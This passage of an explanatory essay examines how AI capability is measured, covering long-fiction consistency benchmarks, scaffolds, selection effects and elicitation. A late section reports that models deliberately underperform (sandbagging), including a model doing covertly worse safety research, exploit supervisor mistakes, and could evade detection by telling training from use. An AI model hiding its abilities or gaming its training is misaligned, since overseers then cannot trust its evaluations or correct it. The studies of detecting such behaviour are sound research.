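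Sales and prizes are also not evidence of who kept the plot consistent. A reader who notices no contradictions in a finished novel cannot tell whether the model made none or whether a second model or an editor fixed them. Finding out would require the outline, the prompts and every draft, including abandoned ones. Salim published that kind of record for a lemma in convex analysis, including the model's mistakes. A similar record for a novel would show how much of the planning the model did itself and how much it followed a plan it was given.

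## Controlled tests of long fiction

Published novels rarely come with a record of their drafts, so researchers have had models write long stories under known conditions and counted the contradictions in them.

### The arithmetic of forty chapters

Suppose a model writes a 40-chapter novel, and each chapter has a 95 percent chance of being consistent with the earlier ones. If the chapters are independent, the whole novel has a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, chance of containing no contradictions. To raise that to 50 percent, each chapter would need a more than 98 percent chance of being consistent.

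Real chapters depend on one another, and later ones are harder to keep consistent because they have far more earlier text to agree with. Wan and Chen (2026) point out in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that characters, events and foreshadowing build up roughly in proportion to length, and that every new passage has to fit all of them. The work of staying consistent therefore grows faster than the story's length. Errors also spread from chapter to chapter. If one chapter changes a character's name and later chapters copy the change, each of them contradicts the earlier text.

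Rereading has the opposite effect. The calculation treats every slip as permanent, but a system that rereads its work may avoid or repair some. If it caught half of its slips, each chapter would have none 97.5 percent of the time, and the whole book would have none 36 percent of the time. If it caught nine in ten, the whole book would have none 82 percent of the time. The same model could therefore fail or succeed at a long novel depending on how well its scaffold checks the work.

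### Contradictions in 9,000-word stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts, each of which calls for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts supply only a premise, and others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. One is for a story about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who runs into a bull moose during a late-night delivery.

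A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the judge. It looks for 19 types of error in five groups: timeline and plot, characters, the rules and geography of the story's world, factual details, and narration and style. For example, in one generated story a lady in Victorian London sends a text message on her iPhone. The judge goes through the story once for each group, picks out passages that might conflict, and checks them in pairs for consistency. For every contradiction, it quotes the passages, explains the conflict and names the type of error, so a person can check its work.

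Longer stories offer more chances for error, so Li and colleagues divide the number of errors by the length. Consistency error density is the number of contradictions per 10,000 words:

density = errors ÷ (words ÷ 10,000)

A story of 8,000 words with 3 errors has a density of 3 ÷ 0.8, or 3.75 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density of its stories, and lower is better.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
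|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 |
| LongAlign-13B-64k | 3.664 | 1,624 |

GPT-5 did best of the 21 systems, and LongAlign, a small model trained for long texts, did worst. Dividing errors by story length matters for models such as GPT-4o, which averaged 0.09 errors per story, the same as GPT-5, but only because it wrote about a seventh as much and did not keep to the requested length.

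GPT-5 made about one reported error per 88,000 words. At that rate, a 2,500-word chapter would be error-free about 97 percent of the time, and a book of 40 such chapters about a third of the time if errors in different chapters were independent. These estimates assume that the judge found every error, but it missed some.

To test the judge, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The judge found 550 of them, and 88 percent of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 14 or 17 percent (the paper gives both figures). They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they were probably reading fast. If natural errors are as hard for the judge to spot as planted ones, the true error densities are nearly twice the published ones. But if professional writers miss most contradictions even when looking for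 them, many of those errors would not spoil a story for an ordinary reader.

The benchmark also treats every apparent contradiction as a mistake, including one that the writer planned as a surprise.

### Where the errors fall

Most contradictions concern factual details or the timeline. Contradictions are more common when the model gets only a premise than when it gets an outline or part of the story. Stories with factual errors also tend to have errors about characters, which is another reason the chapter calculation is wrong to assume that errors are independent.

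When a story contradicts itself about dates, the original fact appears on average 23 percent of the way through and the contradiction at 49 percent. The gap is widest for geographical contradictions, at 31 percent of the story's length, and narrowest for slips in point of view, such as a switch from "I" to "she", at about 5 percent.

Even the widest of these gaps is under 3,000 words in a 9,000-word story. The whole story is about 12,000 tokens, which fits easily in a modern context window. The models were therefore contradicting text that was still in their context, and a larger window would not have helped.

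Li and colleagues also measured how uncertain two of Alibaba's Qwen models were as they wrote. Their measure, entropy, is low when one next token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Entropy was higher in contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole, by 19 percent for the smaller model and 12 percent for the larger. Software could use a rise in entropy to flag passages for checking, but it would also raise false alarms, because names, dates and numbers are hard to predict even when they are right.

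### A running record of the story

ConStory-Bench stories are about a tenth as long as a novel. Longer stories are harder to test, partly because models often miss the requested length when they write a story in one go. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words, 21 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts and 74 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna's came within a fifth of that length.

In September 2026 Wan and Chen described a scaffold called NSTAgent, which has a model write a novel chapter by chapter while keeping a structured record of the story's facts. It works as follows:

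1. The model writes a premise and expands it into an outline with a title, a description and a target length for every chapter. A 100,000-word novel has 40 chapters. The outline then stays fixed.
2. For each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the outline and the current record. It does not automatically receive any earlier chapters.
3. If it wants to check something, it can reread up to three chapters and run up to five searches.
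4. It writes the chapter. The software rejects any chapter more than 20 percent over or under its target length.
5. It may correct specific passages in this chapter or earlier ones.
6. It updates the record and moves on to the next chapter.

The record has three parts. The first describes each character's location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition, and the model replaces the entire description whenever something changes. The second lists past events that are not in the outline but may matter later. The third lists promises to the reader, such as a planted clue or a threatened confrontation, and the model removes each one when the story fulfils it. At the end of one 110,700-word novel, the record was about a sixth as long as the book and contained 17 characters, 153 events and 6 unfulfilled promises.

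Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler scaffold, using the same outlines, in which the model rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. One story concerned a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so the plot depended on birth dates. In the version with the summary, one character was born in 1961, but the model changed this to "approximately 1963" when it rewrote the summary, and a late chapter then gave her a precise birthday in 1963. In the other version, the record gave her birth year as 1969 in every update after she stated it.

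The record can also preserve a mistake. In a horror story, GPT-5.6 Luna called a bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Haldane four chapters later. It entered "Haldane" in the record, and every later mention used the wrong name. NSTAgent does not compare new entries with the earlier text. The model could have searched for the bishop's name, but it almost never searched.

### Measuring a 100,000-word novel

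Wan and Chen first had a judge read each whole story and list its contradictions. It reported an average of 3.7 in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000, about two and a half times as many in stories five times as long. They concluded that the reported rate per word fell because the judge could not list every contradiction in such a long text, not because the writing became more consistent as the novel went on.

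They therefore changed the task of the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It still reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two passages falls within roughly the last 10,000 words. The exception is abandoned plot threads, which it looks for throughout. This makes its list similar in length for every story, though it still has to use the rest of the book to find contradictions.

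To check that the judge could detect contradictions, the researchers inserted pairs of plainly contradictory statements into finished stories, with the two statements in some pairs 101,000 words apart. The judge found 119 of 120. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge had found 93 percent in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53 percent in those of 50,000 or more. The stronger judge could therefore reliably find obvious contradictions even when the statements were far apart, but the test does not show whether it would notice subtle ones.

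The table gives the reported contradictions per 10,000 words in the final part of each story. The figures for 100,000 words come from 50 prompts and the rest from 100.

| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
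| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the record made no difference at 10,000 words but a clear difference at 100,000. With the record, neither model's error density was much higher at 100,000 words than at 10,000. This is good evidence that length alone need not make a story inconsistent, at least under a fixed outline. The record helped more by giving the models better information as they wrote than by prompting repairs, since they corrected earlier passages fewer than three times per story on average. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words, removing either the record or the tools for rereading made the stories less consistent.

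The novels still had 7.2 reported errors per 10,000 words, or nearly two per chapter, far more than in the calculation above, where 95 percent of chapters were clean. Some of these reports were repeats or false alarms. When Wan and Chen inserted pairs of statements that did not conflict, the judge wrongly reported a quarter of them as the type of contradiction under test. It also reported each planted contradiction under about four types on average. Counting each type only once per story lowers the rate at 100,000 words to about 4.9 for both models.

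Generating a 100,000-word novel this way with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $1.32, far less than paying someone to read it. Wan and Chen did not have people evaluate the stories.

### Checking each scene before going on

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a scaffold with the verification step that NSTAgent lacks. The model writes one scene at a time. Before each scene, the system lists what must already be true, what the scene has to change and what must not happen. It then checks the draft against this list and its memory of the story. If it finds a conflict, the model rewrites only the sentences responsible. A scene enters the memory only after it passes. The system also estimates how uncertain the model was when writing each scene, as in the entropy experiment, and checks uncertain scenes more thoroughly.

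ConWriter's developers tested it on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words, ConWriter reduced the error density from 0.66 to 0.33 errors per 10,000 words, or from about 16 reported errors across the 20 stories to about 8.

Some of the other percentages are based on very few errors. With Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the error density fell by 79 percent, but the averages imply that each set of 20 stories contained exactly one reported error. ConWriter's density was much lower because its error appeared in a story that had grown to about 14,000 words. At 12,000 words, the reductions for the three models were between 51 and 59 percent, smaller on average than for shorter stories. ConWriter's developers did not test stories close to the length of a novel, where checking should matter most.

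Error densities from different studies are not comparable, even for the same model. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote without a scaffold, its error density was 0.66 at 12,000 words in the ConWriter test and 6.2 at 10,000 words in Wan and Chen's. Both figures count each type of error once per story. The prompts differed, but the more than ninefold gap probably comes mainly from the judges and their instructions. ConWriter's developers used o4-mini as the judge, as in the original benchmark, while Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro with revised instructions. Small changes to those instructions have large effects. When Wan and Chen left out a marker that the instructions referred to, their judge reported only about a third as many problems in the same stories. A manual check found that the additional reports made with the marker included were about as accurate as the rest.

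A density of 0.1 or 7 is therefore weak evidence by itself of how many contradictions a reader would find in a novel. The reliable results are comparisons within one study, where the same judge reads stories from both methods.

### Reading a long story and writing one

Other tests measure how well a model understands a long story that someone else has written. Fiction.liveBench, a test for writers that asks models questions about long stories, had published results by February 2025, according to the *‘GPT-4 fiction’ directory*. A program can grade the answers to such a test, which avoids most of the problems with using judges.

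Understanding a story is necessary but not sufficient for writing a consistent one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found almost every planted contradiction across 100,000 words, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the same family, produced several reported contradictions per 10,000 words it wrote. A reading question directs the model to the relevant fact, whereas a model writing a story has to recall that fact without being prompted, such as that the bishop it is describing already has a name. High scores on reading tests suggest that a scaffold could catch many errors by asking the model the right questions about its own draft.

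### What readers complained of

People have judged far fewer long AI stories than models have. *AutoFiction* describes an open-source platform with 41 AI-written books in various genres. Readers can review a book, comment on a chapter or annotate a paragraph, and the platform records their reading time. The first readers found interesting descriptions and concepts, but they also found that the novels often lacked long-range coherence and were poorly written, with repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue.

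ConStory-Bench would miss most of these faults because it counts contradictions, and a novel can make the same point in every chapter or have pages of lifeless dialogue without contradicting itself. "Coherence" therefore has two meanings in these studies. In ConStory-Bench, a story is coherent if its facts agree. The readers of the 41 books seem to have wanted the story to develop as well.

Model judges can grade quality directly, but their scores are hard to interpret. Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write five criteria for each prompt and score the stories from 1 to 10. Stories by GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 9.2 at every length with the record, and also 9.2 when it wrote 10,000 words in one go. The judge gave low scores to serious failures, such as 4.9 for stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with an older scaffold, but scores above 9 left little room to separate good stories from excellent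 ones.

Comparing such marks with readers' opinions of published books can make them more meaningful. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected 600 recent books, averaging 121,000 tokens, with their average ratings and reader reviews. They tested three ways for a model to judge a whole book: scoring the parts and combining the scores, revising one assessment while reading, and judging from a summary. Revising one assessment worked least well. Scoring the parts was best for details, and using a summary was more efficient. But a summary leaves out most of the prose, so a judge that relies on one cannot fully assess the dialogue that AutoFiction's readers disliked.

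One benchmark has a model write a story from a novel's synopsis, and a model judge scores the result on eight aspects of narrative quality. The benchmark then ranks the story among more than 4,000 Chinese web novels written by humans. The ranking is more informative than a mark out of ten, though it still depends on a model's judgment. In *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, Wang, Gao and colleagues instead had people evaluate fiction by humans, by models and by the two together, in English and Chinese, using ten measures that range from the whole work down to fine detail.

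### How AI plots differ from human ones

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI fiction differs from human fiction in its plots as well as its prose. They had a model write a prompt that could have produced each of 10,272 human short stories from published books. Five other models then each wrote one story per prompt. Including the originals, the dataset contained 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

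Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models that wrote the AI stories, answered 304 multiple-choice questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the main character's choices decide the ending. Russell and colleagues trained a classifier to separate human from AI stories using these answers. Without the questions about style, the classifier still scored 93.2 percent on a measure that weights the human and AI groups equally and penalises both missed stories and false alarms. With only 30 of the questions, it scored 84.8 percent. The classifier still recognised AI stories after they were edited to make their style more human.

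The AI stories tended to state their themes outright and follow a single, tidy plot. Human writers more often used flashbacks, gave their characters morally ambiguous choices and included revelations that changed the meaning of earlier scenes. The models' stories also resembled one another, while unusual combinations of narrative choices were more common in the human stories. The models differed from each other in smaller ways. Events escalated little in Claude's stories, and GPT's often used gossip to move the plot.

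A story can be recognisable as AI-written and still be good. The comparison also somewhat favoured the human stories, because editors had selected them for publication, while each model had one attempt at a premise taken from someone else's work. Still, the differences match some complaints from AutoFiction's readers, and they affect how to interpret consistency scores. A story told in order along one plot line has fewer facts to keep straight than one with flashbacks and hidden motives, so a model can achieve a low error density by writing a simpler story.

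### Training a model on whole novels

Most chatbots are trained to be helpful, honest and direct. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) argue that this training harms fiction, which needs characters who lie, narrators who mislead and questions that stay open for 200 pages. They work at Pageshift Entertainment, which built its own model for writing books.

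The researchers started with about 6,000 out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Software divided every chapter into scenes, summarised them, and combined the summaries into descriptions of each chapter and then of the whole book. It also wrote a request that a user might have made for that book. The researchers then trained a model to work in the opposite direction, starting from the request and producing the overall plan, the chapter plans and finally the author's original text. Plans and summaries made up 39 percent of the training material, but people had written all of the prose. The model has 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and it had not gone through the usual chatbot training.

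Zierstek and colleagues report that their small model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in writing quality on 360 prompts written for the study. The company tested its own product with its own prompts, so the ranking needs outside confirmation. Still, a small model could plausibly win on prose because its larger rivals were trained for other work. Fine-tuning has also changed readers' preferences in blind comparisons of short excerpts, but *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) cautioned that models could not yet balance coherence, quality, theme and plot across a long narrative without human steering. Zierstek and colleagues likewise list consistency over long texts as a remaining challenge. Training on human novels seems to improve prose more readily than memory for facts, while NSTAgent's record helps more with memory than with prose.

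### Which models these studies tested

| Study or system | Models that wrote the stories | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| ConStory-Bench, March 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others | 8,000 to 10,000 requested |
| StoryScope, April 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 | About 5,000 |
| Pageshift's model, May 2026 | Its own model, against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Designed for whole books |
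| ConWriter, August 2026 | Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano | At least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 |
| NSTAgent, September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna | 10,000 to 100,000 |

None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which produced some of the strongest mathematical results of 2026. The two studies of scaffolds mostly used cheaper models because a single comparison can require hundreds of long stories.

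Newer models have been tested directly on ConStory-Bench prompts, but only on a very small scale. In the ConWriter test, GPT-5 wrote 20 stories of at least 12,000 words without a scaffold, and the judge's scores imply about five errors in total. GPT-5.4-nano, which is newer but much smaller, had about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published scores cover models from 2025 and cheap models from 2026, so they are more likely to understate than overstate what the best current model could do with a good scaffold.

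## Separating the model's ability from prompting, tools and selection

When a language model produces a published theorem or novel, people have also chosen the problem, written the prompt, supplied examples and tools, decided how many times to try, picked a result and perhaps corrected it. Depending on how well they make these choices, the model can look more or less capable than it is.

| Step | Example | How it can mislead |
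|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced the unit distance result | Readers rarely hear about the problems that defeated the model |
| Prompt | Sawhney passed on a hint from a website comment | The hint may contain part of the answer |
| Examples | Researchers showed GPT-5 the proof of a related inequality before the open one | The model may have adapted an argument rather than found one |
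| Tools and scaffold | ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems, GPT-6 Astra alone seven | Readers may credit the model with the scaffold's share |
| Number of attempts | GPT-6 Astra settled Erdős Problem 1 in two of four attempts | A success looks the same after one attempt or after hundreds |
| Selection | Oncologists tested five of the co-scientist's 30 highest-ranked drugs | Expert judgment raises the success rate |
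| Editing | Coral Hart's proofreader removes phrases that sound like AI | The published text is better than the model's output |

Losses from poor testing choices can multiply. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a study of how academics test language models, gives a hypothetical example with nine choices, such as the model version, its tools and whether it may reason before answering. If each choice preserved 90 percent of the model's performance, only 39 percent would remain. Real choices interact, so a good one can partly make up for a bad one.

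The boundary between a model and its scaffold is not obvious. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) counts a required answer format as part of the task, and worked examples, planning routines and retry rules as part of the scaffold. Under that division, a comparison of models has to use the same scaffold for all of them. If testers tune a scaffold for each model, they are comparing whole systems of model and scaffold. But measuring capability, in the sense of the best a model can do with good support, requires that tuning, so it needs a separate experiment from a fair comparison of models.

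### What a failure can show

The independent writer Gwern Branwen experimented with GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, and argued in 2020 that a good sample proves the model can produce it, while a bad one may only mean that the prompt was poor, the examples too few or the settings wrong. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on one test of word meanings, but other prompts later raised its score above 70 percent.

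*GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* makes the same point with story openings. It reports five runs of each of four slightly different prompts, to show how much small changes in wording affected the quality of the writing.

Sampling settings can also cause a model to fail. A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that some critics had used a temperature of zero on prompts where the most likely answer was wrong. The model then repeated the mistake every time, even where sampling several answers at a higher temperature and ranking them would almost always have found the right one. The comment also said that enthusiasts like to share good samples and critics like to share bad ones even more, so anecdotes on both sides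 are selected.

The asymmetry has limits, because a correct answer to a yes-or-no question may be a guess, and a fine paragraph may be memorized from someone else's writing. The prompt may also provide the capability being tested. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt is one that does not itself provide the capability. For example, it may ask a model to translate French like a professional, but it may not include a French dictionary.

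If a model still fails after people have tried many prompts, good tools and a large budget, the failures are some evidence that it lacks the ability. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts.

### Three hundred attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

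1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300. Someone who makes 300 attempts should expect about three successes.

The number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one success is about three divided by the success rate, when that rate is low. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time needs about 30 attempts, and one that succeeds 0.1 percent of the time needs about 3,000. After 300 failures in a row, the success rate is probably below 1 percent, but someone who makes 3,000 attempts may still succeed.

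All this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. That assumption can be badly wrong when the success rate is an average over many problems. If a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, its average is also 1 percent, but 300 attempts at a randomly chosen problem still have only a 1 percent chance of success. GPT-6 Astra's record on Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures falls between these two cases. It settled two conjectures on every attempt, three on some attempts and the other 63 on none. Repeating the run would help with the three it sometimes settled but waste money on most of the others.

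A low success rate matters less when a program such as Lean, rather than a person, checks the proofs. The 299 failures use computing time, but nobody has to read them. The model and the checker together can solve the problem, and an outsider learns more from the total cost than from the success rate per attempt. This is partly why a company might put about 10,000 agents on a problem, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes.

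Novels are different because a person has to pick the best draft. Reading 300 drafts of 100,000 words would take roughly 2,000 hours, about a working year. A program could narrow them down first. If three of the 300 drafts are good, and the program passes 90 percent of good drafts and 10 percent of bad ones, it will pass about 32, including nearly all the good ones. That cuts the reading to about 200 hours. Even a mediocre program is therefore useful, provided that its ratings resemble a reader's.

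That condition is hard to test. The essay *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* points out that readers want different, often conflicting things from fiction. Its author struggled to judge a sample from an OpenAI model because it was metafiction (fiction about writing fiction), which the author seldom read and usually disliked. Expert judges may also be biased, since people who work with language models may want them to write well, and many writers, whose income is at stake, would prefer them not to.

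The person who selects a model's outputs also contributes to the result. Gwern measured progress by the number of poems he had to read to find one worth showing. This was 50 to 100 with the largest version of GPT-2, and about five, sometimes only three, with GPT-3 and a good prompt. Anthologies of chosen poems from the two models might have looked equally good, although the GPT-3 anthology needed far less selection by Gwern.

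### Changing the scaffold but not the model

It was already clear in 2023 that people could greatly improve a model after its original training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted the methods into five groups: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for a little further training. To compare the methods, they estimated each one's "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more compute the original training would have needed to bring the same improvement.

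For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much computing in training, so on those tests the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computing. Showing a model a few solved examples was worth more than a 26-fold increase on one set of language tasks. Having a second program rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best was also worth more than a 26-fold increase on a mathematics test, but each answer took about 200 times as much computing. Further training, where a method needed any, typically used less than 1 percent as much computing as the original training.

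Davidson and colleagues took scores from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. They could often give only a lower limit on a gain, and they warned that a gain on one test might not carry over to another. Developers have also since trained some of the methods into the models. Asking a model to think step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many tests in 2023, but it probably adds less now that models are trained to do so.

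Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested recent models directly and published the hypotheses in advance. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace gave five models 139 of these questions, and each model tried each question three times in each of three scaffolds. In the first, called ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, it plays a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress. In the third, it writes a complete plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

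On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Among the three Anthropic models, the most capable gained the most from the two structured scaffolds on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. If this result holds more widely, testers cannot assume that elicitation will matter less as models improve.

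The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that a software fault ruined. If they count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. ReAct, the weakest scaffold for Opus on the harder questions, also used a different tool for reading the web, so the tool may account for part of the difference. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode throughout to control costs, so the scores are a poor guide to the best these models can do.

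A weak scaffold matters less if it holds back every model equally, which seems to depend on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models. Agreement was high on one test, at 0.85, but only 0.15 on another, where the plausible range ran from almost zero to 0.58. On the tests with low agreement, a different scaffold could easily put a different model first. A scaffold could also change which tasks a model solved without changing its total score much.

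In small experiments, luck can look like an effect of the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold altered GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by up to four tasks. Single runs varied by about two tasks by chance, so the paper presents the result as an estimate, without a formal test.

Uneven tuning effort can also distort a trend drawn through several models. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others. A model may therefore seem to jump ahead only because its scaffold got more tuning. METR treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds.

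None of these experiments required a model to make a discovery or write a novel. The closest comparison in mathematics is between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra alone, and the closest in fiction is Wan and Chen's test of keeping a running record of the story. In both, the better scaffold improved the result by a useful amount, but by far less than the difference between failing every task and succeeding at every task.

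### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

A model's failure would be stronger evidence that it lacks an ability if testers knew their methods could find that ability in models that have it. To check this, researchers have trained models to hide a skill and then tried to recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well at a task only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skill without the password by training the models a little further on correct answers. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one correct example was often enough to bring back most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for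 its better attempts, often recovered most of the skill.

These models were small by today's standards, and a password is an artificial way to hide an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test with a larger model. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify which two. After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, it classified only one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

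Recovering a hidden skill was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding a skill. All the sandbagging models came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers.

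Testers may not have correct answers to train a model on, particularly if it knows more than they do. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) found that a weaker supervisor could still draw out hidden skill in mathematics, science and programming by combining training on examples with reinforcement learning. Neither method was reliable alone. Without the examples, reinforcement learning almost always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, according to a summary from MATS, a research training programme. The combination fails if the model can tell training from ordinary use, because it can perform well in training and still underperform in use. The tasks were also short and single-step, unlike research, as The Decoder points out in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*.

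A model can also underperform even if nobody trained it to hide anything. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

The experiments are more reassuring about exams than about open problems, because testers have the exam answers and can train a model on one or two of them. Nobody can show a model a correct proof of a conjecture that nobody has proved. Training on solved problems from the same field might help, but the evidence is mixed. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one group of problems could recover performance on others, but in the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, training on tests where the models had not been sandbagging did not restore the hidden skills. A failure on an open problem is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability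 than a failure on an exam after training on one or two of the answers.

### Prompts and further training in short fiction

Training can also hide a model's skill at writing fiction. A base model, trained only to continue text, can imitate many kinds of writer. Developers then train it to be a helpful assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer, and its writing becomes more uniform, which researchers call mode collapse. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern (2025) describes a "chatbot prior", a pull towards the assistant's usual style that appears even when the model is editing someone else's prose.

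One of Gwern's remedies is to ask the model for edits, which pull the text toward ChatGPT's style, and then show it those edits as examples of what to avoid. Another is to have it produce many ideas, rank them and develop only the best. Gwern thinks turning mediocre output into something good takes both this kind of intensive search and information about a particular writer's tastes. If so, some of the quality comes from the person, and a story made this way is weaker evidence about the model than one from a short prompt.

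Justis Mills, who writes novels as a hobby, tried simpler instructions in mid-2025. Three months earlier, Mills had argued that AI could not yet write good fiction, and Gwern had replied that a fair test would need scaffolding, plenty of context and a choice among many drafts. Mills asked Claude 4 Opus for a short story about a modern relationship and told it to be subtle, trust the reader and avoid clichés. The result was only passable, so Mills asked for something sparer and happier. The second story was about a woman who skips work and goes to a farmers' market, and Mills thought a decent literary review might accept one like it.

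Readers disagreed about the story. One gave up after the first sentence. Mills thought the phrase "buying vegetables they didn't need" made no sense, but another reader found it touching because the couple had gone to the market to be together, not to shop. Mills could not tell whether the new model was better or whether older ones could have done as well with the right prompt.

A few months later, *Experiments With Sonnet 4.5′s Fiction* tried examples instead of instructions. Its author put all of their own stories into the model's context window and asked for a new one that kept what was funny and moving about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about a man who joins a gym for feelings, and the author found the story good enough to be "mildly dispiriting". Commenters liked some of the jokes but thought the story was weaker than the author's own work, because it lost energy towards the end and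 resolved everything too happily. One said that a protagonist who goes to therapy and gets better was the most typical Claude plot possible. The examples seem to have changed the model's prose more than its plot.

One commenter added that writing a whole story from a single prompt is the hardest test. People who write with a model see it improve gradually, while those who only try single prompts see little change for a long time and then a sudden jump. Two people could therefore form very different views of how fast the same models were improving.

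Longer prompts are not necessarily better. *$300 for the best sci-fi prompt* describes a contest for prompts that would make GPT-4 write science fiction. The winner was one of the simplest, at 59 words, and a prompt of 1,100 words came a close second. These trials are all small and informal, and in the two Claude trials the readers knew that a model had written the stories.

The best experiment on short fiction avoided both problems. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample excerpts and descriptions of the author's style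 and the passage's content. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts in pairs, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors, training it a little further on that author's complete books. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt. An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI excerpt.

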